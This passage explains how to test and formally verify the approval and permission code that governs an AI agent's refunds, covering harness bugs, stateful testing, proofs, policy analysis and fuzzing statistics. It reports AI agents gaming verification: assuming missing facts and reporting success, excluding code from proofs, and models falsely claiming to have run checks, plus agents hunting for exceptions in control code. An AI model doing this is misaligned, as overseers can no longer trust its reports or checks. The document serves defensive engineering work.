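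The most common symptom, with 108 issues, was a silent error, where the agent carried on normally but produced a wrong result. There were also 71 crashes, 34 cases where an error message replaced the normal output, 33 retry loops and nine hangs. The table groups the issues by what the model did:

| Trigger | Issues | Fixed by a change to the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored an instruction | 67 | 11 |
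| Gave a tool an unexpected value | 62 | 22 |
| Replied in a format that the parser didn't expect | 49 | 18 |
| Took a valid action that the harness couldn't manage | 23 | 2 |
| Claimed something that wasn't true, such as having run a check | 20 | 1 |
| Returned an empty reply | 12 | 1 |
| Exceeded the context window, for example with a huge tool result | 11 | 2 |
| Used the name of a tool or argument that doesn't exist | 11 | 5 |
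| Total | 255 | 62 |

Unexpected output values usually crashed LangChain (11 of 12 issues), but Gemini-CLI often returned the error to the model, which then kept retrying (13 of 29 issues). Because the effects differ between harnesses, a team that changes its harness should repeat these tests.

Some failures become visible only after the error. In one of the hangs, Codex stopped a command that had timed out, but a process started by that command kept running and Codex went on waiting for its output. A test that checked only whether the timeout worked would have passed, so tests should also check that the system can handle the next action.

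Developers changed the harness in 24% of the issues and attributed another 15% to the model. In 46% they joined the discussion but didn't settle where the fix belonged, and in 15% no developer replied. Users wrote harness changes for 114 of the issues, but developers merged only 43 of those. Chen and colleagues suggest making repairs easier to test by saving the model output that triggered a bug and replaying it, instead of waiting for the model to produce it again.

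Many of the merged changes checked a tool's arguments before using them, which would suit control code well. Others made a parser more tolerant, such as one that now accepts "Not relevant (NO)" where it previously required a plain yes or no. Tolerance is riskier in an approval check, because a parser that searches a reply for the word "approved" would also find it in "not approved". The shop should refuse the refund if the reply isn't in the agreed format.

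The study doesn't count permission checks separately, and it includes only issues that had some discussion or a proposed fix. Like the earlier bug counts, it probably understates silent errors.

### Using an approval only once

Stateful testing generates sequences of events and checks the system against a simple model after each event. In the shop's model, an approval is in one of four states: requested, approved, used or expired.

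| State | Event | Next state | Does money move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | A person approves | Approved | No |
| Requested or approved | The hour runs out | Expired | No |
| Approved | The assistant submits the approved refund | Used | Yes |
| Approved | The assistant submits a different large refund | Approved | No |
| Used | The assistant submits the same refund again | Used | No |
| Expired | A person approves, or the assistant submits the refund | Expired | No |

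After every event, the test checks that each approval has released at most one payment. It also checks that the payment matched the approved order and amount and was made before the approval expired. `decide` would fail the test as soon as a sequence contained the same approved refund twice.

The generator can also restart the system or deliver a message a second time. Suppose it has six kinds of event: approve a refund, submit the approved refund, submit a different refund, let an hour pass, restart, and repeat the last message. There are 7,776 sequences of five events, so a program can try them all. There are about 60 million sequences of ten, so it would probably have to sample those.

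Restarts are hard to handle correctly. If the code pays a refund and then marks the approval as used, a crash between the two steps leaves the approval unused, and the refund can be paid again after the restart. If the code marks the approval first, a crash before the payment can leave the customer without a refund.

In a common solution, the code gives each payment a fixed identifier, and the payment service ignores repeated requests with the same identifier. This makes the request idempotent, meaning that sending it twice has the same effect as sending it once. After a restart, the code also checks with the payment service whether the payment went through.

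Xu's experiments show why both parts matter. In 200 trials with a crash or a repeated request, each of the simpler versions of the software repeated the action 117 times, and the full version never did. In 100 trials with lost or delayed replies, each simpler version repeated it 66 times, and the full version again never did. When Xu switched off only the step that checks the database for what happened, the software still didn't repeat any actions, but in all 100 trials with a crash after the action, it couldn't determine whether the action had taken effect.

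The full version handled about a seventh as many actions per second as the fail-open one. It still handled 42 per second on Linux, which is enough for most shops. Xu built both the software and the test database, and the trials reused 24 cases, so the results show that these mechanisms can work but not how often real systems fail.

An approval can also become invalid before it expires, for example if the customer decides to keep the television. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rechecks each approval just before the action runs, as Zhu and Wang's protocol does. In a scripted replay of 42 cases, the system identified 15 approvals that later changes had made invalid. It held 14 of the actions and compensated for one that had already taken effect. The paper compares it with a system designed never to recheck, so the result illustrates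 the problem but doesn't show how common it is. The shop can test for this by adding "the order changes" to its list of events.

### Controlling the order of events

Suppose two copies of the refund service receive the same approved refund at almost the same moment. Each checks the approval, pays, and marks the approval as used. These six steps can interleave in 20 ways, and in 18 of them the customer gets two refunds. The other two are safe because one copy finishes before the other starts. But if the steps take a few milliseconds, an ordinary test will nearly always produce one of the safe orders.

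The fix is to check the approval and mark it as used in a single operation that the other copy can't interrupt. Each copy then has two steps, which leaves six possible orders, and none of them results in a double payment. Rivet's *Approvals*, part of the documentation for a system that runs agents, describes the same idea applied to people's answers. The system accepts the first valid response to a permission request and tells anyone who responds later that the request is no longer pending.

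Deterministic simulation makes rare orders of events easy to test. It replaces the clock, the network and the task scheduler with versions that the test controls, so a developer can repeat any failure exactly. The simulator in *Formal Model Guided Conformance Testing for Blockchains* (2025) has a clock that jumps from one event to the next, so tests don't have to wait in real time. On a real clock, 10,000 tests of a 30-second timeout would take 83 hours if run one after another.

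FoundationDB's *Simulation and Testing* describes simulating a whole cluster of database servers in a single-threaded process. The developers run tens of thousands of simulations every night and estimate that they have run the equivalent of about a trillion processor-hours in total.

In *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node*, Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues (2021) report what they found by testing ShardStore, storage software for Amazon S3, with related methods. ShardStore had over 40,000 lines of code. The team wrote reference models, 450 lines in total, that do the same job as ShardStore with much simpler data structures. Before each deployment, the tests ran tens of millions of random sequences of operations, including crashes and disk failures, and compared ShardStore with the models.

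After an injected disk failure, the tests accepted a read that returned no data, but not one that returned the wrong data. The shop could use a similar rule that lets the system refuse a valid refund during a fault but never pay an invalid one.

To test concurrency, the team used two tools that control the order in which parallel parts of a program take their steps. Loom tries every order, but only for small pieces of code. Shuttle picks orders at random and can handle much larger tests, some with over a million steps.

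Together, these methods stopped 16 bugs from reaching production. Five affected ordinary operation, five involved crashes and six involved concurrency. Two of the 16 were in the reference models. One failing sequence had 61 operations, including nine crashes, and the testing tool automatically shortened it to six operations with one crash.

One of the concurrency bugs resembled the double refund. A clean-up task could discard newly written data because another task hadn't yet recorded that the data was in use. The fix locked that part of the disk until the record was complete.

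The tests also missed a bug they should have caught, because every test used such a large cache that the code for fetching data from outside the cache hardly ever ran. A person found the bug during code review, and the tests found it too once the team made the cache smaller. The shop could make a similar mistake by giving every test approval a very long expiry time. Bornholt and colleagues also had no effective automated way to test crashes and concurrency together, so a crash while two refunds are in progress may need separate tests.

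A simulated clock can also distort the results. *Time Semantics and Liveness Artifacts in Adversarial Consensus Simulation* (2026) examines simulators in which each scheduled event moves the clock forward. A simulated attacker who controls the order of events can then influence timeouts, which might not be possible in the real system. If every event in the shop's simulation moved the clock forward a minute, 60 harmless messages would make an approval expire. The test should therefore control the clock separately from the order of events.

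## Does a proof make fuzzing unnecessary?

Even a long fuzzing run tries only some of the possible refunds, approvals and sequences of events, while a machine-checked proof can cover all of them. Developers state formally what the code should do and give an argument that it always does so, and a program called a proof checker verifies every step. The proof establishes only the statement the developers wrote, and it holds only if everything the code runs on and interacts with works as they assumed.

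For the shop's function `decide`, the statement could be:

For every order o, amount a and list of approvals A, `decide` returns "pay" if and only if a ≤ 500 or A contains an approval for o and a.

The proof follows the code:

1. If a ≤ 500, line 3 returns "pay", as it should.
2. If a > 500 and A is empty, line 5 returns "hold". No approval exists, so this is correct.
3. Otherwise the loop examines each approval. Line 8 returns "pay" only after finding one for o and a. Line 9 returns "hold" only after the loop has examined the whole list without a match.

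The proof covers every possible amount, while the refund grammar has only four. But `decide` still pays the same $740 refund twice, because the proved statement doesn't mention used approvals. The proof also assumes that the database supplied the right approvals, that Python compares numbers correctly and that the calling code pays only after "pay".

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, point out that a checker can't verify that a formal model matches the real program, or that the statement is what people wanted. In one of their examples, an AI model had to formalise a deliberately wrong claim, that if 3ˣ = 5 then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The AI declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the condition is never met and the false claim becomes provable. The shop would have the same problem with a property about refunds that are both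 over $500 and under $400.

### Amazon's replacement engine

AWS customers write rules about who may use their data and services, and an engine older than Cedar applies those rules over a billion times a second. By 2019 the engine's developers struggled to be sure that changing it wouldn't alter some customer's access. In *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues describe the four years they spent building a replacement that would make the same decisions.

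They wrote the new engine in Dafny, a language for proving programs correct, and translated it into Java with their own compiler. The specification and proofs take 11,570 lines, about four times as many as the engine itself. The proof covers the Dafny code that the compiler translates, whereas Cedar's developers wrote their production code by hand and tested it against a proved model.

The specification was executable, so it could answer requests like a slow, simple engine. The team compared an early version of it with the old engine on generated rules and requests, and found 13 differences. They also proved 52 lemmas, smaller statements that should follow from the specification. One is that a rule denying a request overrides any rule that allows it.

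The team next used shadow testing, which runs a new system beside the old one on live traffic and compares their answers, while only the old system's answers take effect. Throughout 2023 they raised the share of requests compared from 0.1% to 100%. They found seven mismatches, all of which came from the specification rather than the proofs or the tools.

In one case, the team had dropped milliseconds from dates and times to make the proofs simpler, assuming nobody would need them. The old engine kept them, and they occasionally changed a decision. In the shop, an approval might expire 0.2 seconds after three o'clock and the refund arrive 0.6 seconds after three. Without fractions of a second, the two times look equal, and a rule that accepts refunds up to the moment of expiry would allow this one. The lemma about denials couldn't reveal the mismatch, since it holds with or without milliseconds.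 Other mismatches involved unusual text and patterns with wildcards.

The team tested eight versions this way. The last agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ samples, or about 12 days of traffic at a billion requests a second. It went live in early 2024. The old engine ran in shadow mode for another month, and the two engines' results did not differ.

The proofs were still useful. The new engine is three times as fast, and Chakarov and colleagues never saw an optimisation change a decision, because they proved each one before deploying it. But agreement with the old engine doesn't show that the decisions are correct. If the old engine had misapplied a rule, the new one would too. AWS accepted this because its customers depended on the existing behaviour. A shop with no earlier system could run `decide` in a trial mode for a month and compare the results with its staff's decisions.

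### Bugs outside the proved code

In early 2026, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, and proved it correct in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original.

That April, as described in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on the blog kirancodes, the blog's author had Claude fuzz the library. He removed the theorems and documentation first, so that Claude wouldn't give up on code it knew to be verified. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and completed 105,823,818 runs. They found no memory errors in the library's own code, but they did find two other bugs:

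- Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses, had an integer overflow in a size calculation, which led to a buffer overflow. The repair is to check the calculation before reserving memory.
- The library's archive parser trusted a size stated in the file and could run out of memory. The repair is to compare that size with the real size of the file.

Nobody had proved anything about the parser. The runtime bug is more serious, because it affected every version of Lean up to that point and every proof about a running Lean program assumes the runtime is correct. A refund check proved correct in Lean would have depended on that runtime.

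The clean result for the library itself is impressive, but the proofs aren't the only reason for it. Lean's type system already rules out many memory errors. The fuzzers also looked mainly for crashes and memory errors, so they hardly tested the theorem about getting the original data back.

The proof checker can also have bugs. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) describes a fault that let Lean's checker accept proofs of false statements, including 0 = 1. Lean has several independent checkers, and disagreements between them expose bugs that one alone would miss, according to slides from Lean (2026). But one of the independent checkers also accepted a false proof, so comparing it with Lean's own checker would not have exposed the bug.

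The fault required malicious code to run inside Lean, so honest mistakes are unlikely to have produced false proofs. An AI agent rewarded for finishing a proof is a more realistic concern. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, commented that AIs are "really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels". Lean's developers had a fix ready within a day or so of the report. Brossard advises teams with security-critical proofs to recheck them on the repaired version.

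### Turning a fuzz target into a theorem

A property that a fuzzer tests on millions of inputs can also serve as the statement to prove. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) applies this idea to 123 open-source libraries, with Theorem, a company that specialises in proofs. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026).

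The method takes an existing fuzz target and generates the statement that no input under 64 megabytes crashes it. Claude then tries to prove this about the compiled program. If Claude finds a bug, it repairs the library and proves the statement about the repaired version. The project covered 239 fuzz targets and found hundreds of bugs, including some that appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers are unlikely to reach.

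Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) object in *Pre-QED* that a fuzz target usually makes one fixed series of calls, so a proof about the target covers only that series. In their example, a small library lets a program read data in pieces. The library's fuzz target reads one piece and stops, and a proof can show that this is always safe. But a program that reads a second piece can run past the end of the data, because the library compares the size of the request with the total size of the data instead of the amount left.

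A proof about a target that submits only one refund would have the same gap, because it couldn't rule out a second payment on one approval.

Lim and colleagues suggest targets that turn their input into any permitted series of calls, and have published such targets for 29 libraries. Proofs about these targets are harder because the series can be any length. But the targets resemble the generators used in stateful testing, so a team can fuzz them while it waits for a proof.

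### Checking the rules themselves

Testing or proving the engine can't reveal that somebody wrote the wrong rule, but automated policy analysis sometimes can.

Let A(r) mean that the rules allow request r. The analysis turns A into a formula and has a solver search for a request that satisfies a condition:

- If no request satisfies A(r), the rules deny everything.
- If no request satisfies "not A(r)", the rules allow everything.
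- If some request satisfies "A_new(r) and not A_old(r)", a change to the rules allows something that they used to deny.

Unlike a fuzzer, the solver doesn't have to try requests one by one. If somebody changes the shop's refund limit from "at most $500" to "less than $500", the solver can search for a refund that only the old rule allows. It will find exactly $500, an amount that random tests rarely include.

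AWS gives four examples for AgentCore:

| Rules | What the analysis finds |
|---|---|
| Allow a refund if the customer's tier is Gold and also Platinum | The rule can never allow a refund, because the author wrote "and" instead of "or" |
| Allow a bulk discount on at least 100 items, or on fewer than 100 | The rule allows every bulk discount |
| Allow gold customers refunds under $100, but forbid gold and platinum customers refunds under $500 | The second rule cancels the first |
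| Change a ban on bulk discounts for limited-edition products so that it applies only above 200 items | The change allows more, such as a discount on 73 limited-edition items |

The last change is easy to misread, because adding a condition looks stricter. Here it narrows an exception, so more orders get the discount.

AgentCore runs the analysis when an administrator attaches a rule, and also when someone has a model translate a rule from ordinary language into Cedar.

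The analysis can't check whether a rule matches what the company intended, though. AWS's example rule that refuses a refund of exactly $500 isn't contradictory and doesn't apply to every request, so only comparing it with a correct statement of the limit would reveal the error. The analysis also doesn't detect a gateway left in trial mode.

An analyser can have its own bugs. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes a framework for proving Cedar's analyses correct. The framework took 663 hours to build, but modelling five analyses and proving them correct with it took one working day. A demonstration tool then found possible mistakes in three of the eight example applications that Cedar's developers had published, so people who know the language well still write rules with unintended overlaps.

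The proofs assume that the solver is correct. AWS's production analyser is also a separate program in Rust, and the team compares it with the proved version every day on random inputs.

### Proof first or testing first?

Proving code correct used to take too much work for most teams to consider it as a replacement for fuzzing. The developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, needed about 20 person-years to verify about 8,700 lines of code. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that AI reduces this work, because a model can keep proposing proofs and the checker rejects any that are invalid. He would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review that code.

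*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) supports the claim about cost. AI agents wrote a collection of security software and proved all 49,280 statements that the verification tool required. One component took about six hours of human supervision, while a similar one took a junior developer six weeks. Philipp estimates a saving of 20 to 40 times, but this rests on a single comparison. For most of the collection, the proofs show only that the software runs without errors such as overflows. The equivalent proof for a refund check would show that it doesn't crash, but not that it makes the right decision.

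Proof can also find bugs that testing has missed. *Federated Formal Verification* (2026) reports three bugs in production software that neither memory-error detectors nor the existing fuzzing inputs had revealed.

Proof also lets an operator use control code from a model they don't trust. The model can write both the code and the proof, as long as people control the statement being proved and the proof checker is sound. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* suggests that security may no longer have to depend on patching one vulnerability after another. Galois sells formal verification, so it has an interest in that view.

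Philipp's experience shows why people need to control the statement. One agent couldn't prove part of an encryption program, so it told the tool to assume the missing facts and reported success. After Philipp banned this, an agent excluded code from the proof. In another program, an agent swapped two fields when deriving an encryption key. Every proof still succeeded because nobody had specified the order of the fields. The error appeared only when the program exchanged messages with OpenSSH, a widely used program that follows the same standard.

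Testing is a quick way to find such mistakes before anyone attempts a proof. In Andrews and Zhang's *Formalizing CPython* (2026), AI agents copy the functions of Python's main implementation into Lean. They test each copy against the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. Without these tests, the agents could spend hours proving facts about a function that Python doesn't contain. The proofs have still led to 418 bug reports, so the testing didn't make them redundant.

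The shop should therefore start by testing. It can compare `decide` with `should_pay` in minutes, and a disagreement gives a specific refund that a manager can judge. Once the two agree, a proof can extend the result to every amount and every list of approvals. The balance differs for other parts of the control code:

| Part | What to prove | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Decision logic, such as `decide` | That it follows the written rules for every input | Examples that people have approved, especially at the limits |
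| Permission rules | That they contain no contradictions and that a change has only the intended effect | Whether they match what the company wants |
| The states of an approval | That no order of events in a model leads to a second payment | Whether the real code behaves like the model |
| Parser | That it never crashes, once the format is stable | Malformed and unusual input, from the start |
| Links to the monitor, approvers and payment service | Little, because other people's software can change | Timeouts, late replies and live traffic |
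| Settings and routes around the gateway | Little, because the faults lie outside the code | The deployed system |

Payment workflows suit modelling because they have few states but many possible sequences of events. *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (2026) describes checking a real payment workflow with a model checker, a program that explores every sequence of events in a model. The checker found seven gaps. In one, the workflow marked orders as paid when the payment provider had authorised only part of the price. The researchers confirmed this gap by running the unmodified code against a simulated provider, which ruled out a mistake in the model.

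Proofs also need maintenance. At Amazon, most changes to the code or its environment broke at least one proof, sometimes delaying a release by up to 14 days. A refund limit that changes once a year is therefore a good candidate for proof, unlike code that connects to a new tool every week.

When a proof fails just before a release, a team may be tempted to weaken the statement instead of fixing the code. For example, if someone changes the shop's statement from "an approval for o and a" to "an approval for o", the checker will accept a function that ignores the amount. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) warns that such weakening is hard to detect because it looks like ordinary engineering judgement, and recommends reviewing changes to a specification as carefully as changes to code.

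## Which technique finds which bug, and what does a clean run prove?

Few teams have time to use every technique in full. To see what each one contributes, suppose the shop has a program that handles a whole refund, from reading the amount to paying it:

```
 1  def handle_refund(order, text):
 2      amount = parse_amount(text)
 3      if amount <= 500:
 4          decision = "pay"
 5      else:
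 6          try:
 7              found = approvals.take(order, amount)
 8              decision = "pay" if found else "hold"
 9          except Timeout:
10              decision = "refuse"
11      log(order, amount, decision)
12      if decision == "pay":
13          payments.send(order, text)
14      return decision
```

Here `text` is the amount as the model wrote it, such as "740.00". The function `take` looks for an approval of this order and amount, then marks it as used. The payment service reads the amount from the same text.

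The program follows the shop's written rules. But the manager also meant to limit the assistant to $5,000 a day in refunds without approval, and nobody wrote that down. So the program already has one fault, and small changes can add five more:

| Fault | Change to the code | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong boundary | Line 3 uses `<` | The shop holds a refund of exactly $500 |
| Misread amount | `parse_amount` stops at a comma | The check reads "1,250.00" as 1, so the shop pays $1,250 without an approval |
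| Timeout as permission | Line 10 sets the decision to "pay" | The shop pays every large refund while the approval service is down |
| Wrong approval | Line 7 ignores the order number | An approval for $740 on order 1182 releases $740 on order 1183 |
| Incomplete log | Line 11 leaves out the amount | Staff can't see how much the shop paid |
| Missing rule | None | The assistant can pay out any total in a day |

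The shop's three written tests pass with every one of these faults.

### Exposing each fault

On the 72 cases from the refund grammar, comparing the program with `should_pay` again exposes the wrong boundary, and it also exposes the wrong approval in four cases. Checking that every payment over $500 has a matching approval exposes only the wrong approval.

None of the 72 cases reveals the misread amount, because they contain no commas. The generator needs another rule that writes amounts with commas, such as "1,250.00". A stand-in payment service then records $1,250 while the log shows $1. `should_pay` could still miss this fault if the test gives it the output of `parse_amount`, because both programs would then use $1 and approve the payment. The test should instead give `should_pay` the number that the generator started from. The fix is to parse the text once and send the resulting number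 to the payment service.

The program with the timeout fault also passes all 72 cases if the stub for the approval service always answers. If the stub times out, 36 of the cases reach line 10, and the faulty program pays all 36. The property about approvals catches 32 of these. In the other four, a matching approval exists, but the program never received it. To catch those, the test needs the rule that no money moves without a decision.

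Any of the 72 cases exposes the incomplete log, but only if the test reads the log.

No automatic oracle catches the missing daily limit, because `should_pay` and the properties all come from the written rules. A test could still help a person notice the gap by simulating a busy day and reporting the total that the assistant paid without approval. A manager who saw a total of $40,000 would probably object.

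| Fault | Technique | What the test must include | Oracle | Could a surviving mutant have shown the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong boundary | Differential testing | A refund of exactly $500 | `should_pay` | Yes |
| Misread amount | Grammar-based fuzzing | An amount with a comma | Comparison of the request, payment and log | Yes, if the tool also changes the parser |
| Timeout as permission | Fault injection | An approval service that doesn't answer | No payment without a decision | Yes |
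| Wrong approval | Grammar-based fuzzing | An approval for the same amount on another order | The property about payments over $500 | Yes |
| Incomplete log | Any test that reads the log | Any refund | Comparison of the request, payment and log | Yes, if the tool changes logging calls |
| Missing rule | Review by a person | A day's total | What the manager intended | No |

These answers come from reasoning about 14 lines of code, not from an experiment.

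Mutation testing finds none of the six faults directly, because it measures the tests and not the program. But a tool with suitable operators can create mutants with every fault in the table except the missing rule. All of these mutants survive the three written tests, and a person still has to read them, as in the Oathpost study. The missing rule has no line of code to change, so no mutant can reveal it.

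If the program already has the boundary fault, the correct version is one of the surviving mutants, and whoever reviews that mutant has to ask which version the shop wants.

### What ten million clean runs show

Suppose the team repairs all six faults, runs n generated refunds and sees no failure. If a share p of such refunds would fail, and the tests are independent of one another, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

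```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n
```

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. A failure rate above 3/n would produce at least one failure in more than 95% of such runs.

Ten million clean runs therefore put the bound at 3 in 10 million. A platform that handles a million refund calls a day could still have about one failure every three days. The true rate may be much lower, or zero. To bring the bound down to one failure a year, the team would need about 1.1 billion clean runs, which would take 13 days at a millisecond each.

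The bound applies only to inputs that come from the same distribution as the test inputs. Suppose the generator never writes a comma, but one live refund in 1,000 contains one and the program misreads it. The live failure rate is then over 3,000 times the bound, and running more tests with the same generator won't expose the failure. Cedar's tests missed the group-membership bug for the same reason. The bound also covers only failures that the oracle can detect. Finally, it assumes that the tests are independent, and a coverage-guided fuzzer violates this assumption because it builds new inputs from earlier ones.

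Test results no longer predict how often faults will occur in live use if an agent is searching for an exception. Suppose one request in a billion triggers a fault. Ten million random tests have a 99% chance of missing it, and ordinary traffic of a million calls a day would hit it about once in three years. But an agent that has found the request can repeat it at will, and 3/n doesn't measure how hard the request is to find. The shop can make the search harder by alerting staff when an agent receives unusually many refusals.

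### Estimating what the fuzzer hasn't seen

A clean run also leaves open how much of the program's behaviour the fuzzer has yet to reach. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrows a method from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species a survey has missed. Each test input is like an animal in the survey, and each distinct behaviour, such as a path through the code, is a species. If many species have turned up exactly once, there are probably many more to find. With f₁ such species after n inputs, the estimated chance that the next input shows something new is

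U ≈ f₁/n

Böhme ran AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads images:

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen exactly twice | 70 | 42 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Estimated share of paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |
| Crashes | 0 | 0 |

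The estimated share of paths found depends on f₂, the number of paths seen exactly twice. The number still missing is roughly f₁²/(2f₂), which after 12 hours is 447²/140, or about 1,427. AFL had found 4,944 paths by then, or 77.6% of the estimated total of 6,371. After a week of fuzzing, the estimated total had fallen to 5,408, so AFL had probably found about 91% of the paths at 12 hours. The early estimate of the share was too low, but it correctly indicated that longer fuzzing would find more paths.

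U is an upper bound on the chance of finding a new bug, as long as the test counts a bug as a new species. A wrong payment can take the same path as a correct one, so the shop should record both the path and whether its payment property held. The estimate also covers only inputs that this fuzzer can generate, so if the generator never writes a comma, the estimate excludes bugs that only commas trigger.

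Later work has found that the simple estimate can err in both directions. It can be far too high when one input reaches many parts of a program at once. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which the 100th input enters a rarely used region and reaches about 1,000 parts that no other input has reached. The estimate jumps to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reached at least one such part, which gives an estimate of 0.03. On eight real programs with purely random fuzzing, the median error of their method was a fifth of the simple estimate's. A tester who stopped at a fixed level of risk would have wasted seven times as much time with the simple estimate.

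*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) reports that the simple estimate of residual risk is too low for coverage-guided fuzzers. These fuzzers build on what they discover, so the chance of hitting a particular bug rises during the run. An engineer who trusted the estimate might stop a run that should have been orders of magnitude longer. For a permission check, underestimating the risk is more dangerous than overestimating it, because it makes the code look safer than it is.

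It is still unclear how well such methods estimate how much code a fuzzer can reach. Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, point out that nobody knows the true total for a large real program, and they plan to test 12 estimators on generated programs whose totals are known. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, plan to check a proposed rule to wait until the fuzzer has reached as many parts of the program exactly once as exactly twice before trusting an estimate. Böhme's run had not met this condition after a day, with 95 paths seen once and 42 seen twice.

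### The cost of the next bug

Extra computing power finds known bugs faster but is a poor way to find new ones. *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) analysed over four processor-years of fuzzing on almost 300 programs. With twice as many machines, a fuzzer finds the same bugs in half the time. But finding each additional bug in the original time takes exponentially more machines, for example twice as many for every new bug.

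The explanation lies in how much bugs differ in rarity. If bug i appears in a share pᵢ of inputs, the expected number of bugs found after n inputs is the sum over all bugs of

1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

Suppose a program has one bug that affects one input in 1,000, another that affects one in 10,000, and so on. Each bug then takes about ten times as many inputs to find as the one before.

Böhme and Falk simulated thousands of machines by rescaling the discovery times in their recorded runs, as if machines could share every discovery instantly. Real machines can't, so finding bugs may take more computing than they estimated. But *UltraFuzz* (2020) reports that a well-organised group of fuzzers achieved a speed-up greater than its number of machines, and argues that this might threaten the law. A larger speed-up would reduce the computing needed to find any bug, but rare bugs would still need far more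 than common ones. Code coverage followed the same pattern in an earlier seven-day experiment, which *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) summarises. It kept growing, but roughly logarithmically.

Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* bases the decision to continue on how the cost of more runs compares with the cost of the bugs they would prevent. After ten million clean runs, the large platform could still make up to 0.3 wrong payments a day, or $222 if each is for $740. Another 90 million clean runs take 25 hours and lower this maximum to $22 a day. The next tenfold reduction takes over ten days and saves at most another $20 a day.

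Improving the tests is often much more efficient than running the old ones longer. One grammar rule for commas would expose the misread amount within a few tests, while the old generator could run for a year without finding it. An agent looking for an exception can also change its method, so one fuzzer's slow progress doesn't show that the agent would be equally slow.

### How far to trust comparisons of fuzzers

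Published comparisons are a weak guide to which fuzzer to use. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018), Klees, Ruef and colleagues examined the experiments in 32 research papers and found problems in all of them. They then compared AFL with AFLFast, a modified version of AFL, using more than 50,000 processor-hours, to see whether such problems matter.

Fuzzing results vary from run to run, and they also depend on the starting file and the length of the run. On one program, a single AFL run found about 1,200 crashing inputs and a single AFLFast run found about 800, but over 30 runs the median was 400 for AFL and almost 1,250 for AFLFast. AFLFast found over 1,000 crashing inputs in that program when it started from an empty file, but only 24 when it started from a small valid file, against AFL's 23. On another program, AFL had found no crashing inputs after 13 hours but had found 39 after 24 hours.

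Counting crashes can also greatly exaggerate the number of bugs. AFL's method of removing duplicates left 57,142 "unique" crashing inputs for one program, but nine patches fixed all the crashes. Klees and colleagues recommend repeated runs of at least 24 hours, several sets of starting inputs, statistical tests, and counting known bugs instead of crashes.

Researchers have been slow to follow this advice. *SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing* (Schloegel et al., 2024) reviewed 150 papers from 2018 to 2023. According to *The Unbearable Randomness of Fuzzing* (Zhang, Malmain et al.), more than 60% of them had no statistical analysis, and 55% used fewer than ten runs in at least one experiment.

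Even 20 runs may be too few. Zhang, Malmain and colleagues compared nine repetitions of an experiment that ranked 11 fuzzers on 22 programs. The ranking stayed the same on only one program, and in one case the second-best fuzzer dropped to ninth. If results typically vary by 5% between runs, their formula gives about 27 runs of each fuzzer to reliably detect a 5% difference, and about 570 to detect a 1% difference.

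Comparing fuzzers by the number of bugs they find, as Klees and colleagues recommend, can give inconsistent rankings. Madadi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *In Bugs We Trust?*, split sets of test programs into random halves and ranked fuzzers on each half. The two halves' rankings agreed strongly when based on code coverage, but when based on bugs found they agreed only weakly on one benchmark and moderately on another, probably because bugs are so rare. The shop could instead compare fuzzers by how many mutants of its own refund program they kill, since mutants are more plentiful than real bugs.

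### Where to start with limited time

A team that can't do everything could work in this order:

1. **Confirm the rules with the person responsible for them.** Every oracle depends on the rules, and only a person can supply a missing one such as the daily limit. A dozen examples, including a refund of exactly $500 and a busy day's total, may take an hour.
2. **Try a forbidden refund on the deployed system, through every known route to the payment service.** A gateway in trial mode lets every forbidden refund through, and so does a route that bypasses the gateway. This check takes minutes with a test account.
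3. **Make each service fail in turn.** The program has few error handlers and ordinary traffic rarely runs them, but one wrong line can release every large refund during an outage.
4. **Generate refunds and check them with several oracles.** The payment property, `should_pay` and the comparison of records can all use the same stand-in payment service, so each extra oracle costs little. Together they catch four of the six faults above.
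5. **Mutate the program and read the survivors.** This should come before the team relies on a clean run, because a test with a weak oracle can pass whatever the code does.
6. **Test sequences of events.** A single request can't reveal a second payment on the same approval. This comes later because it takes a model of the approval's states and a clock that the test controls. A team that has already seen duplicate payments should do it sooner.
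7. **Run the tests for longer, or prove the decision logic.** Both cost more for each bug found, so they make sense once the cheaper steps stop finding anything. A proof is the better choice if the rules seldom change and an agent might search for exceptions.

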